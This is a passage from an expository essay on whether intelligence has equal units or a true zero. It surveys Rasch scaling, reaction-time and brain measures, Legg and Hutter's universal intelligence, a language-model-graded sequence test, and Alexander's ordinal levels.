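Later methods allow for chance. Domingue's 2012 dissertation, *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved a statistical test that Karabatsos introduced in 2001. The improved version could distinguish simulated results that met the conditions from those that didn't. An existing test scale that had seemed to pass under the older method failed under the new one. A 2014 article by Domingue with the same title applied the approach to a reading test designed to have equal units.

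Departures from the Rasch model may matter little in everyday use. When Domingue fitted the model to certain data that violated its assumptions, the estimates of low abilities were too close together, but this had only a small effect on simulated evaluations of schools and teaching programmes. Such distortions are a greater problem for a claim that one person has several times another's ability, because small errors can add up over a long stretch of the scale.

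Many studies are also too small for such a check. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* reports simulations with 250 and 1,000 test-takers, using tests that varied in length and range of difficulty. With 250 people, the method often missed violations built into the simulated data, but with 1,000 it worked fairly consistently. Samples of 1,000 are common in large testing programmes, so developers who claim equal units could check that claim.

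### Other spacings that fit equally well

Even a test that passed every check would not determine how to space people's abilities. Three people at 0, 1 and 2 logits are equally far apart, but on the scale of A they are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the upper gap is nearly three times the lower one. Both scales predict the same success rates, because subtracting difficulty on the logit scale is equivalent to dividing by it on the scale of A. Conjoint measurement shows that there is a scale on which the contributions of ability and difficulty add up, and it fixes the units of that scale, but it doesn't show that this scale is the right one.

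Rasch illustrated the problem with cubes that have sides of 1, 2 and 3 cm, and so volumes of 1, 8 and 27 cm³. The cubes are in the same order by either measure, but the steps between them are equal in side length (1 cm each) and unequal in volume (7 and 19 cm³).

Rasch's defenders borrow an answer from the physicist Norman Campbell, who held that measurement needs a rule for combining things. If we melt two wax cubes into one, their volumes add up but their side lengths don't, so volume is the right scale for the amount of wax. If we instead place the cubes side by side on a shelf, their side lengths add up to the length they fill, so side length is the right scale for shelf space. We can't combine two people's abilities as we can combine cubes, so we have no such operation to help us choose between logits and odds.

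Physicists face a similar choice. They could replace every mass with its logarithm and make the same predictions, but they use ordinary mass because it keeps many laws simple, including those for balances and collisions. Logits simplify one law, which relates ability and difficulty to the chance of success. The case for logits would be stronger if they also simplified descriptions of how people learn or how ability depends on the brain.

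Thurstone's zero also depends on a choice of spacing. If the spread of ability grows in proportion to the distance above zero, taking logarithms gives every age group roughly the same spread and moves the zero to minus infinity. Ability would no longer follow a normal curve on the new scale, but Thurstone's straight lines showed only that some scale makes neighbouring age groups normal together, not that ability itself is normal.

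### W scores

The main practical use of these units is to follow growth. The Woodcock–Johnson tests, a widely used American battery, report W scores, which are Rasch abilities in a more convenient unit:

W = 500 + 9.1 × θ

Here θ is zero for the average ten-year-old. With this multiplier, each ten-point increase in W triples the odds of passing an item. A person whose W score equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. The chance rises to 75% when the score is ten points above the difficulty and 90% when it is twenty points above.

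The average W score is about 452 at age five, 500 at ten and 520 at 22, and it stays near 520 until at least 35. The standard deviation among adults is about 10.5, so the gap between the average ten-year-old and the average adult is about as large as the gap between the average adult and an adult with an IQ of 130. IQ scores don't allow this comparison, because the average IQ is 100 at every age. W scores can also show that a child has improved while falling behind classmates who improved more.

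The standard deviation of W scores is about 12 at ages five to eight and about 9.5 at ages nine to 17. On Thurstone's scale for the language test, by contrast, the spread more than doubled between Grade II and Grade XII. The tests are different and the W figures are noisy, but two methods meant to give equal units lead to opposite conclusions about whether children become more alike as they grow up. W scores also couldn't be used to find Thurstone's zero, the point where the spread vanishes, because their spread gets larger towards the younger ages.

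### Above the hardest item

Neither method can place an item that nobody passes. Thurstone noted that such an item is above the whole group, but the results don't show how far. The same is true of a person who passes every item. In the Rasch model, the probability of a perfect score keeps rising with ability, so no finite estimate of ability fits best. Perline and colleagues had to leave out the eight people with perfect scores on the parole items.

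A test with no questions beyond a certain level can't show growth beyond it, so the remedy is to add harder items. Thurstone suspected that doing so would change the common view that mental growth stops in the mid-teens. On his scale, average ability was still rising at 14 with no sign of levelling off. Developers could extend a scale past the best human in the same way, if they had test-takers who passed some of the new items and failed others. Elo ratings for chess players and the index that the research group Epoch AI publishes for AI models use related methods.

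To keep the old unit, the new test-takers must also fail some of the items that people sometimes pass. If they hardly ever do, the connection to the old unit depends on rare mistakes. A test-taker who gets 99% of the hardest human items right is 4.6 logits above those items, and one who gets 99.9% right is 6.9 logits above. Nine fewer mistakes in a thousand answers therefore add 2.3 logits, or 21 W points, slightly more than the gap between the average ten-year-old and the average adult. In this case, it is hard to dismiss Michell's objection that the Rasch model's unit comes from people's errors.

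The harder items must also test the same ability as the easier ones, and strong correlations between neighbouring tests don't guarantee this. Bayley averaged the scores of the children in her study over successive periods from the first months of life to the age of 18. Scores in each period correlated with those in the next at 0.57 or more, and above 0.9 in the school years. But scores from the first three months correlated at only 0.05 with scores at 17 and 18.

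## The view that time and brain capacity supply the units

Item response models get their unit from how often people make mistakes. Another approach borrows units from physics. One second is the same length for everyone, and zero seconds is no time at all, so time is on a ratio scale. Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at Berkeley, argued in *Clocking the mind* (2006) that research on mental ability should therefore rely on mental chronometry, which measures how many milliseconds people take to do very simple tasks.

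Jensen wanted to answer questions that we can't answer with test scores. For example, we can tell whether ten-year-olds vary more in height or in weight by dividing each standard deviation by the average. We can't do the same for spelling and arithmetic, because the scores have no true zero. Jensen thought ordinary tests worked well enough for schools and employers, but in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, Haier (2014) reads him as proposing that scientists replace the concept of intelligence with the speed of information processing. Haier himself holds that only a ratio scale could prove that someone's intelligence has increased.

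### The Hick task

The best-known task in this research is named after W. E. Hick, who published it in 1952. In Jensen's version, a person holds down a "home" button with one finger. Up to eight other buttons, each with a light, are arranged around it. After a beep and an unpredictable wait of one to four seconds, one light comes on. The person lifts the finger from the home button and presses the button next to the light. The reaction time is the interval between the light coming on and the finger lifting. The tester then varies the number of choices between one, two, four and eight by covering or uncovering buttons.

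People react more slowly when there are more lights, and each doubling of the number adds about the same delay. This is Hick's law:

reaction time = a + b × log₂ n

Here n is the number of lights, a is the reaction time with one light, and b is the delay that each doubling of n adds. The quantity log₂ n is the amount of information in bits. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so it takes three bits to pick out one light from eight. If b is 25 milliseconds per bit, the person processes information at 1 / 0.025 = 40 bits per second.

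Jensen gave the task to three groups of young adults. One group worked in a sheltered workshop, which provides jobs for people with disabilities. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Group | Average IQ | One light (ms) | Added per bit (ms) | Eight lights (ms) | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University students | 120 | 295 | 25 | 370 | 40 |
| Vocational students | 105 | 323 | 35 | 428 | 29 |
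| Workshop employees | 75 | 483 | 96 | 771 | 10 |

The university students were 1.6 times as fast as the workshop employees with one light, 2.1 times as fast with eight lights and 3.8 times as fast in bits per second. All three comparisons use a ratio scale, but the size of the students' advantage depends on which one is used.

The rate also depends on the hand movements the test requires. When 25 university students only had to lift a finger and didn't have to press a second button, the added delay fell from 26 to 17.7 milliseconds per bit. This raised their rate from 38 to 57 bits per second, a bigger difference than the one between the university and vocational students. Jensen knew that small differences in equipment changed the results, and urged laboratories to adopt one standard apparatus. That would make their results comparable, but it wouldn't show which apparatus gives the true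 rate at which a mind works.

Hick's law also fails near the bottom of the human range. It didn't hold on average for 60 adults with severe intellectual disabilities, whose average IQ was about 40, and people with IQs below 20 couldn't do the task. Bits per second therefore wouldn't help find the zero point Thurstone was looking for.

### How closely speed tracks test scores

Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, tested 2,196 people in and around Glasgow who were about 30, 50 or 69 years old. People with higher scores on a general intelligence test tended to react faster. When people only had to press a button as soon as a zero appeared, the correlation between reaction time and test score was between −0.27 and −0.32, depending on age. When they had to choose among four buttons, it was between −0.44 and −0.53, which means that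 reaction times on this task account for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the variance in scores. Sheppard and Vernon's 2008 review of 172 studies, which covered many kinds of speed measure, found a weaker average correlation of −0.24.

Time limits may explain some of this relationship. The Glasgow test allowed ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each, so quick people had an advantage even if they reasoned no better. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* describes earlier research that separated reasoning ability from the effect of a time limit. In that research, speed at a clerical task, finding target items on a page, correlated with the effect of the time limit but not with reasoning. Reaction times may behave differently, since responding to a light is a different skill.

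Researchers first expected the slope of the Hick line (b), but not the reaction time with one light (a), to predict intelligence. But as Der and Deary recount, later studies found that average reaction times, even with no choice to make, predict test scores better than the slope does. Jensen blamed statistical problems, including the slope's low reliability as a measure of individuals. He may be right, but this is a difficulty for his project, because the rate in bits per second comes from the slope.

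Recordings of the brain's electrical activity show a much closer relationship between speed and intelligence. In a sample of 122 people, the speed of the brain's later responses, which reflect higher-order processing, explained about 80% of the variance in general intelligence. If large samples confirmed this figure, it would be hard to dismiss speed as a minor factor, but it still wouldn't follow that someone whose brain responds in half the time is twice as intelligent.

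### Speed multiplied by memory

The German researchers Siegfried Lehrl and Bernd Fischer proposed a unit that combines speed with memory:

capacity (bits) = processing speed (bits per second) × memory duration (seconds)

They measured speed by timing people as they read random letters aloud. Each letter counts as about five bits, because five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a letter of the alphabet. They measured memory duration by the number of digits or letters a person could repeat after hearing them at one per second. Someone who reads 20 letters in 6.7 seconds processes about 15 bits per second. If that person can hold 5.4 seconds' worth of items, their capacity is about 80 bits.

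Capacity in bits has a true zero, so one person can have twice the capacity of another. But the number of bits depends on which possibilities the tester counts. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 counts as about ten bits, and a letter drawn at random from the alphabet counts as about five. Adults can read a short, familiar word about as quickly as a single letter, so the same reader's measured processing speed would roughly double if the test used words instead of letters.

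Memory span also depends on the material. In *Das Problem kognitiver Invarianten bei der Diagnose geistiger Leistungen*, Lüer and Lass (2012) examined a measure that Cavanagh proposed in 1972, which multiplies memory span by the time it takes to search memory for one item. Cavanagh expected the result to be about the same for digits, words, shapes or any other material. In experiments with 96 German and 96 Chinese participants of similar age and education, the German average ranged from 190 to 354 milliseconds, depending on the material. For the names of geometric shapes, the averages were 190 for the German participants and 296 for the Chinese participants, who could memorise each name as a single syllable. The 56% difference is therefore poor evidence of a difference in intelligence. Lehrl and Fischer's measure is a different product, but memory span is a factor in both.

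### Brain size

Brain volume is another candidate. In UK Biobank, total brain volume has a correlation of about 0.28 with the general factor after adjustment for age and sex. In meta-analyses of smaller studies, its correlation with test scores is about 0.24. Brain size therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in test scores among people. The number of neurons might be a better measure, since volume also includes other cells and blood vessels. But researchers can count neurons only after death, and usually from samples of tissue, so there is little evidence about how well neuron counts predict individuals' test scores.

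Haier suggests using the density of grey and white matter in particular brain regions, and expressing each person's results as a profile of standard scores relative to a norm group. But converting the measurements to standard scores would discard the true zero that made a physical measure attractive.

### Why the units don't carry over

Height is measured on a ratio scale and helps people play basketball, but it doesn't supply a unit for basketball skill. A player who is two metres tall isn't 25% better than one who is 1.6 metres tall. Height also correlates with IQ, at about 0.20, which isn't far below the correlation between brain volume and IQ. Jensen used the correlation between height and IQ as an example of one with no functional connection behind it, because the taller of two siblings is not, on average, more intelligent.

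Speed and brain size are probably more closely connected to intelligence than height is, but even a causal connection wouldn't be enough to supply units of intelligence. Heat makes the mercury in a thermometer expand, but a column twice as long doesn't mean the room is twice as hot. Converting the column's length into a temperature takes a theory, and psychologists have none that relates milliseconds or cubic centimetres to intelligence.

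Without one, different physical measures give conflicting ratios. The university students scored 45 IQ points higher than the workshop employees and processed 3.8 times as many bits per second. Brain volume has a standard deviation somewhat below 10% of its average and a correlation of 0.28 with IQ, so people 45 IQ points apart would differ in brain volume by only about 8%. One could defend saying that the higher-scoring group is 3.8 or 1.08 times as intelligent, and the measurements provide no basis for choosing between the two ratios.

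Reaction time also has its zero in the wrong place. A reaction time of zero would mean unlimited speed, not an absence of intelligence, and a person who never responded would have an infinite reaction time. Jensen rejected dividing one by the reaction time as a remedy, because a speed has to be an amount of something per unit of time. Measuring speed in bits per second puts the zero at the right end, but it brings back the problems with the slope.

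The best evidence for a meaningful ratio comes from data by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt that Jensen reproduced. Rabbitt gave 15 simple tasks to 101 people aged 61 to 83 and compared those with lower and higher scores on an intelligence test. When he plotted one group's average times against the other's, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line:

lower group's time = 1.33 × higher group's time − 0.07 seconds

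By this equation, the groups are equally fast on a task that takes 0.2 seconds, but the lower-scoring group takes 29% longer on a task that takes the higher-scoring group 1.75 seconds. One explanation is that both groups need about 0.2 seconds to see the signal and move, and the lower-scoring group takes a third longer to do everything else. If so, a single ratio, which IQ points cannot provide, describes how the groups compare on all 15 tasks.

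But the ratio compares speeds on tasks that nearly everyone can do. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* gives the classical definition of a mental speed task as one so simple that anyone could solve it with enough time, which excludes problems that some people can't solve however long they have. In 1927, Edward Thorndike distinguished speed from the level of difficulty a person can manage. When two people can do the same tasks at every level of difficulty but one takes less time, he suggested calling that person "quicker" rather than "better", to avoid implying that speed and level share a common measure.

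Harder tasks would require reasoning, but people would then make mistakes, and researchers would have to decide how many milliseconds each mistake should count as. Jensen himself warned against combining times and errors in one formula without a theory to justify it.

### Faster animals, machines and minds

Jensen pointed out that a ratio scale lets us compare the weight of a mouse with that of an elephant. We can also compare reaction times across species, but it would be a mistake to treat them as measures of intelligence. A housefly can take off before the person trying to swat it has reacted. A simple circuit that connects eight lights to eight switches would respond in less than a millisecond, and just as fast with eight lights as with one. Its Hick slope would be zero, so its rate in bits per second would be infinite. Jensen's scoring rules would exclude its responses, because he treated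 any reaction time below 150 milliseconds as a false start.

If a human mind ran a thousand times faster but reasoned no better, it would process 40,000 bits per second instead of 40. If bits per second were units of intelligence, it would be a thousand times as intelligent. It would get more questions right on a test with a tight time limit. With unlimited time, it would finish sooner but get the same questions right as before.

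Lehrl and Fischer's formula gives a different result. If everything in this mind ran a thousand times faster, including forgetting, its processing speed would rise from 15 to 15,000 bits per second, but its memory duration would fall from 5.4 seconds to 5.4 milliseconds, so its capacity would still be about 80 bits. On this measure, speeding up every process wouldn't make a mind more intelligent. But if its memories lasted as long as ours, its capacity would be about 80,000 bits.

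Extra speed can still make up for a lack of insight, as with the person who adds up the numbers from 1 to 75 one at a time, but how much it helps depends on the problem. A mind a thousand times faster can check a thousand times as many names on a list in an hour. But if it is solving a puzzle by trying every sequence of moves, with two options at each move, each further move doubles the work. The same speedup then lets it look only about ten moves further ahead, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

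## The view that intelligence can be defined for any possible mind

Some computer scientists define intelligence mathematically, for anything that takes in information and acts on it, instead of starting from people's test scores, reaction times or brains. Such a definition could put people, chimpanzees and machines on one scale that wouldn't have to end at the most intelligent human.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

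The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known definition in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and gave a fuller account in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common and concluded that intelligence is an ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

In their framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. The rewards define the goal. In chess, for example, the agent might get a reward for winning. The agent isn't told the rules, so it has to learn what earns rewards. Its total reward in any environment can't exceed 1.

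The "wide range" consists of every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so Legg and Hutter couldn't give them all equal weight. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, which favours the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, followed by 58.

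The complexity of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity. The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ(π) is the intelligence of agent π, and the sum runs over all environments μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

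Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the agent earns rewards by always pressing the left button. In the second, it earns them by alternating between left and right. The third is chess. The numbers are invented, and a real program for chess would be much longer than ten bits.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
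| Always left | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternate | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0 = 0.325. The chess program scores 0.5/4 + 0.5/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.188, so by this measure the learner is about 1.7 times as intelligent. Legg and Hutter wanted this sort of result. They expected a very low score for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it could only play chess.

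### A scale with a ceiling

A perfect agent in the three-environment example would score 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.376. That is only 16% more than the learner's score, so no agent could be twice as intelligent as the learner. In the full measure, the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI, but a computer could run agents that come as close to its score as we like.

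This ceiling follows from the choice of weights, so it isn't evidence that minds can't go far beyond ours. Mastering any single complex environment adds almost nothing to a score. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a mind that mastered it when no human could would gain at most that much. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance in environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determines an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. This may be an overstatement, since complex environments are so numerous that their tiny weights can add up.

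An agent needs intelligence even to get the lowest possible score, because it must work out what earns rewards and then avoid it. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this is as difficult as getting the highest score. An agent that acts at random scores higher than the minimum, and exactly 1/2 if the weights are suitably symmetrical. Since the bottom of the scale doesn't represent an absence of intelligence, the ratio between two agents' scores compares their expected rewards, but not how many times more intelligent one is than the other.

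### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, or equivalently on the programming language. The computer used to calculate complexity is called the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines changes complexities by no more than the length of a translator. This hardly matters for many purposes, but in Legg and Hutter's formula each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a 20-bit translator can change weights by a factor of about a million.

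Suppose we switch to a machine with chess built in, on which chess takes 1 bit, "always left" takes 3 and "alternate" takes 4. The learner now scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/16, or about 0.16. The chess program scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/16 + 1/2, or about 0.59. This makes the chess program 3.7 times as intelligent as the learner, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2006 that the reference machine could affect how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter later proved that without some such restriction, any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. They also proved that an AIXI designed for one machine can score almost zero on another.

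One of their proofs uses an environment in which the first action determines all later reward. One choice leads to "heaven", where the agent gets the full reward forever, and the other leads to "hell", where it gets nothing. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever else it can do. This changes the machine less than it might seem to, because all the other environments keep their relative weights. Each of those weights is divided by 1,000, which is equivalent to adding about ten bits to every other program.

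Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If two agents behave differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. We can therefore reverse the order of any two such agents by choosing a machine that gives enough weight to the right environment. This is a worse problem than unequal units, because Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't even rank minds until someone chooses a machine.

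One could object that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter call their own examples unnatural, but they don't know how to identify a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to do so in 2010 by looking at how easily machines can simulate one another, but found that his method had no solution. We could require a machine to have short translators to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard machine. Still, these proofs concern the worst case and don't show how much the choice among reasonable machines would matter in practice.

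### Levin's measure of difficulty

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. They suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that Leonid Levin introduced in 1973, which also takes running time into account:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ of p's running time), over all programs p that produce x

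Levin complexity measures how hard it is to find a pattern by trial and error. Suppose the shortest program behind a sequence is ten bits long and takes 1,000 steps to run. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit programs, so running each of them for 1,000 steps takes about a million steps, or 2²⁰. The sequence's Levin complexity is about 20 bits, because the program's length contributes ten bits and log₂ 1,000 contributes about ten more. Each additional bit, whether from length or running time, doubles the search.

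A searcher doesn't know the program's length or running time in advance. Levin showed how to divide time among all possible programs so that the search still takes 2^Kt steps, up to a constant factor. This number of steps is an upper limit on the difficulty of a problem, because someone with a relevant insight can skip most of the search.

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this idea in 1998 to build the C-test, which consists of letter series like those in IQ tests. They generated the series with programs for a very simple computer and calculated each one's difficulty from its program. They accepted a series only if every simple explanation gave the same next letter. The series a, b, b, c, c does not qualify. If the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and so on, the next letter is c. If the rule is to write a once and every later letter twice, the next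 letter is d.

### C-test ONE

In *Artificiality's First Exam* (October 2026), Hernández-Orallo introduced C-test ONE, a successor to the C-test. He wanted to grade the difficulty of questions before any person or machine could solve them. François Chollet's ARC puzzles, which grew out of the same mathematics, can't do this because their difficulty grades depend on human performance.

The original C-test's simple computer had no general knowledge, so it couldn't recognise even the days of the week as a familiar series. Hernández-Orallo replaced it with small language models. A program is now a description in ordinary words, such as "the kings and queens of England". The length of a description depends on the probability the model gives each word. A word with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten. The running time is the number of tokens (words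 or parts of words) the model processes before finishing its answer.

One item combines Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. It begins 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday. Test-takers see 13 terms, which include sweet, sour, salty and bitter, and the next term is umami. The main reference machine, the model Qwen3-14B, returned to "sweet" instead. The hint "basic tastes" didn't help, but "5 basic tastes" did. That hint counts for 31.6 bits. The model used 1,184 tokens, which adds log₂ 1,184 = 10.2 bits, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits. Twelve other models each tried the item three times and got it right in 14 of 36 attempts. Their most common mistake was also to leave out umami.

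Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 sequences, each from a rule, and could consistently reproduce 107 of them when given only the rule. Sequences were then removed if Qwen3-14B's estimates showed a rival explanation of similar complexity, which left 71. Of these, Qwen3-14B could correctly continue 51 when given some description of the sequence, and only those were kept. No model had to discover a rule unaided, so a weak model could grade items that much stronger models fail.

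The twelve test-takers ranged from a model with 1.5 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An answer counted as correct only if all of the next five terms were right.

| Difficulty (bits) | Items | Correct, all twelve models | Correct, six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

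The rank correlation between difficulty and accuracy was −0.79. Simpler measures of difficulty did nearly as well. The correlation was −0.78 without running time and −0.70 using just the number of characters in an item's minimal full description. These results are good evidence that patterns are harder to find when they take longer to describe. They don't test well whether Levin was right to include time, because the longest run allowed was 12,000 tokens, which adds only 13.6 bits.

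Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which it would get half the items right, according to a curve fitted to its results. Ability measured this way is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, 143 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 for each of the two smallest models. For the ten models that also appear in Epoch AI's index, the rank correlation between ability and index score was 0.76.

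The ten items above 190 bits, which go up to 380 bits, lie in what Hernández-Orallo calls the "supra-intelligence window" of GPT-5.6 Sol, where its fitted success rate is below one in three. GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly in 27% of its attempts at these items, and solved two of the ten on most attempts. With so few items, the share of such problems it could usually solve might be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

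At least two of the ten items are probably easier than their grades suggest. Qwen3-14B needed a description that spelled out familiar lists, such as the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow, but the six strongest models solved these two on most attempts. The other eight were hard for every model. On the 380-bit item, the twelve models gave one correct answer in 36 attempts.

### Whether the bits form a ratio scale

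Hernández-Orallo argues that bits of difficulty form a ratio scale. He tested this by repeating the calculations with two other reference machines, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. If the machines' scales share a zero and differ only in their units, as metres and feet do, their results should be proportional.

The abilities calculated with the three machines were close to proportional. Those calculated with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those calculated with Qwen3-14B, and those calculated with Phi-4-reasoning were about the same as those calculated with Qwen3-14B. The lines relating the three pairs of machines had intercepts of +7, +1 and −3 bits, which are within the margin of error of zero. The machines also ranked the twelve models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

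This agreement is much closer than Leike and Hutter's proofs suggest it might be. But all three machines are language models trained on human writing, and two belong to the same family. Even so, there were signs of bias. When Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning each attempted 28 of the items, each model's own estimates predicted its successes and failures better than the other model's estimates did.

The location of zero also depends on the unit of time. A model with 14 billion parameters performs roughly 28 billion arithmetic operations per token, so counting operations instead of tokens would add about 35 bits to log₂ of the running time for every item. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability would rise from 160 bits to about 195, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 87 to 122. The ratio between them would fall from 1.8 to 1.6, and the ratio between GPT-5.6 Sol and the smallest models would fall from 16 to about 4.

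The proportionality check is poorly suited to finding such an error because Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning give nearly equal numbers, and adding 35 bits to both would leave them nearly equal. The comparisons with Qwen3-8B are more informative, but even there the line would move by only about 17 bits.

We could drop running time and count only the bits in the description, since this hardly affects the correlation with accuracy. An item would then score zero if the reference machine, Qwen3-14B, needed no hint to solve it, which was true of 15 of the 51 items. But this zero depends on what Qwen3-14B can already do, and a model that could solve only those 15 items would still have some intelligence.

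The choice between logits and odds recurs here as a choice between bits and search steps. An item of 160 bits has twice the difficulty of an item of 80 bits, but it requires a search 2⁸⁰ times as long, or about a trillion trillion times. The number of steps also has a true zero, so we could measure ability in steps instead. A model with an ability of 160 bits would then be about a trillion trillion times as able as a model with 80 bits, rather than twice as able. Bits are more convenient, but the mathematics of search doesn't make them the correct units of intelligence.

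Some patterns are easy to state but practically impossible to find. For example, a sequence could consist of the first byte of a standard cryptographic hash of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule is short, but its output looks random. Qwen3-14B can't calculate hashes, so these items fail certification. With a more capable reference machine that could, they would get a low difficulty even though nobody could solve them.

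C-test ONE also covers only sequences, which are in English and mostly from Western culture. Finding the rule behind a series is part of intelligence, but the test doesn't require planning or learning by acting, both of which matter in Legg and Hutter's environments. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as the next step. No people took the test, so we can't yet use it to measure how far any model is above or below a human, and chimpanzees couldn't take it.

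### Alexander's infinite levels

The mathematician Samuel Alexander, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, doubts that ordinary numbers can represent every level of intelligence. He imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing other agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. If every significant improvement adds at least one point, the designed agents' scores must eventually exceed any finite score, including the master's. A scale of ordinary numbers would therefore rule out this scenario, which Alexander sees no reason to consider impossible.

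The improvements could add 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and never reach 1, which is how infinitely many agents fit below AIXI on Legg and Hutter's scale. But later improvements would then add almost nothing to the score, even though all of them are significant. Alexander's example is therefore a problem for anyone who wants both ordinary numbers and equal units. Measurement theorists usually exclude such cases by assumption. Conjoint measurement, for example, assumes that enough equal steps will cover any distance.

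Alexander uses ordinal numbers, which continue past the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal is ω (omega), followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω·3 and ω². The designed agents could be at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the master at ω.

Computer programs can stand for these numbers. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints only that program stands for 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that runs forever, printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, stands for ω. In general, a program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those whose programs it prints. Writing a program for ω² requires noticing the pattern in ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. Alexander conjectures that each step of this sort takes more intelligence than the one before.

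Alexander's idealised agents believe no falsehoods and do nothing but derive theorems forever. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a program and knows that the program stands for an ordinal. This tests only one kind of knowledge, and Alexander accepts that one real mind may be ahead of another in some respects and behind in others.

Alexander's levels rank agents but don't give them amounts of intelligence. Michell requires that the order in which we add two magnitudes not affect the total, but the usual addition of ordinals fails this condition. If one person joins the front of an endless queue, it is still an endless queue, so 1 + ω = ω. But if that person stands behind the whole queue, the queue now has a last person, so ω + 1 is different from ω. Alexander's definition uses only the order of the levels, so we couldn't use it to determine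 whether a machine was as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

Alexander also uses these levels to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Suppose a machine designs a successor. The designer knows the successor's code and, if it has done its job well, knows that the successor believes no mathematical falsehoods. It can therefore write a program that prints every program the successor recognises as standing for an ordinal. The designer knows that this new program also stands for an ordinal, which is greater than any the successor knows. For example, if the successor knows programs for all the finite numbers and nothing more, the designer's program stands for ω. So the designer is at a higher level than its successor.

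Even people who reject ordinals as a measure of intelligence have to accept the part of this result that rules out an endless chain of such designers, because a descending series of ordinals always ends. Alexander concludes only that an intelligence explosion isn't inevitable. He also notes that the argument fails if two machines each write half of a successor's code and keep it secret from the other, because neither then knows the whole code.

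A more ordinary loophole is that designers rarely have the knowledge this argument requires. Engineers can train a system and have good reason to trust it without being able to prove that all its mathematical beliefs are true. Similarly, a teacher can help a student become a better mathematician than the teacher without any such proof about the student's beliefs.

The assumption of unlimited time matters even more. The designer's advantage is that it could eventually derive everything its successor knows about ordinals, and more, but people who expect an intelligence explosion are thinking of what machines can do in days or years. A successor that found in a week what its designer would need a million years to derive could still rank lower on Alexander's scale.

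## The view that no single scale exists

Legg and Hutter's formula requires a weight for every environment, but nobody has found a natural way to choose the weights, and perhaps no choice is correct. On this view, intelligence is a collection of abilities, and any total score depends on how much weight the test's designer gives each one. This position is milder than Michell's because it allows that each ability might have equal units of its own, as height and weight do, even though centimetres can't be converted into kilograms.

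### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend this view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue against what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. People who expect AI to progress from narrow systems to human level and then to superintelligence usually have such a line in mind.

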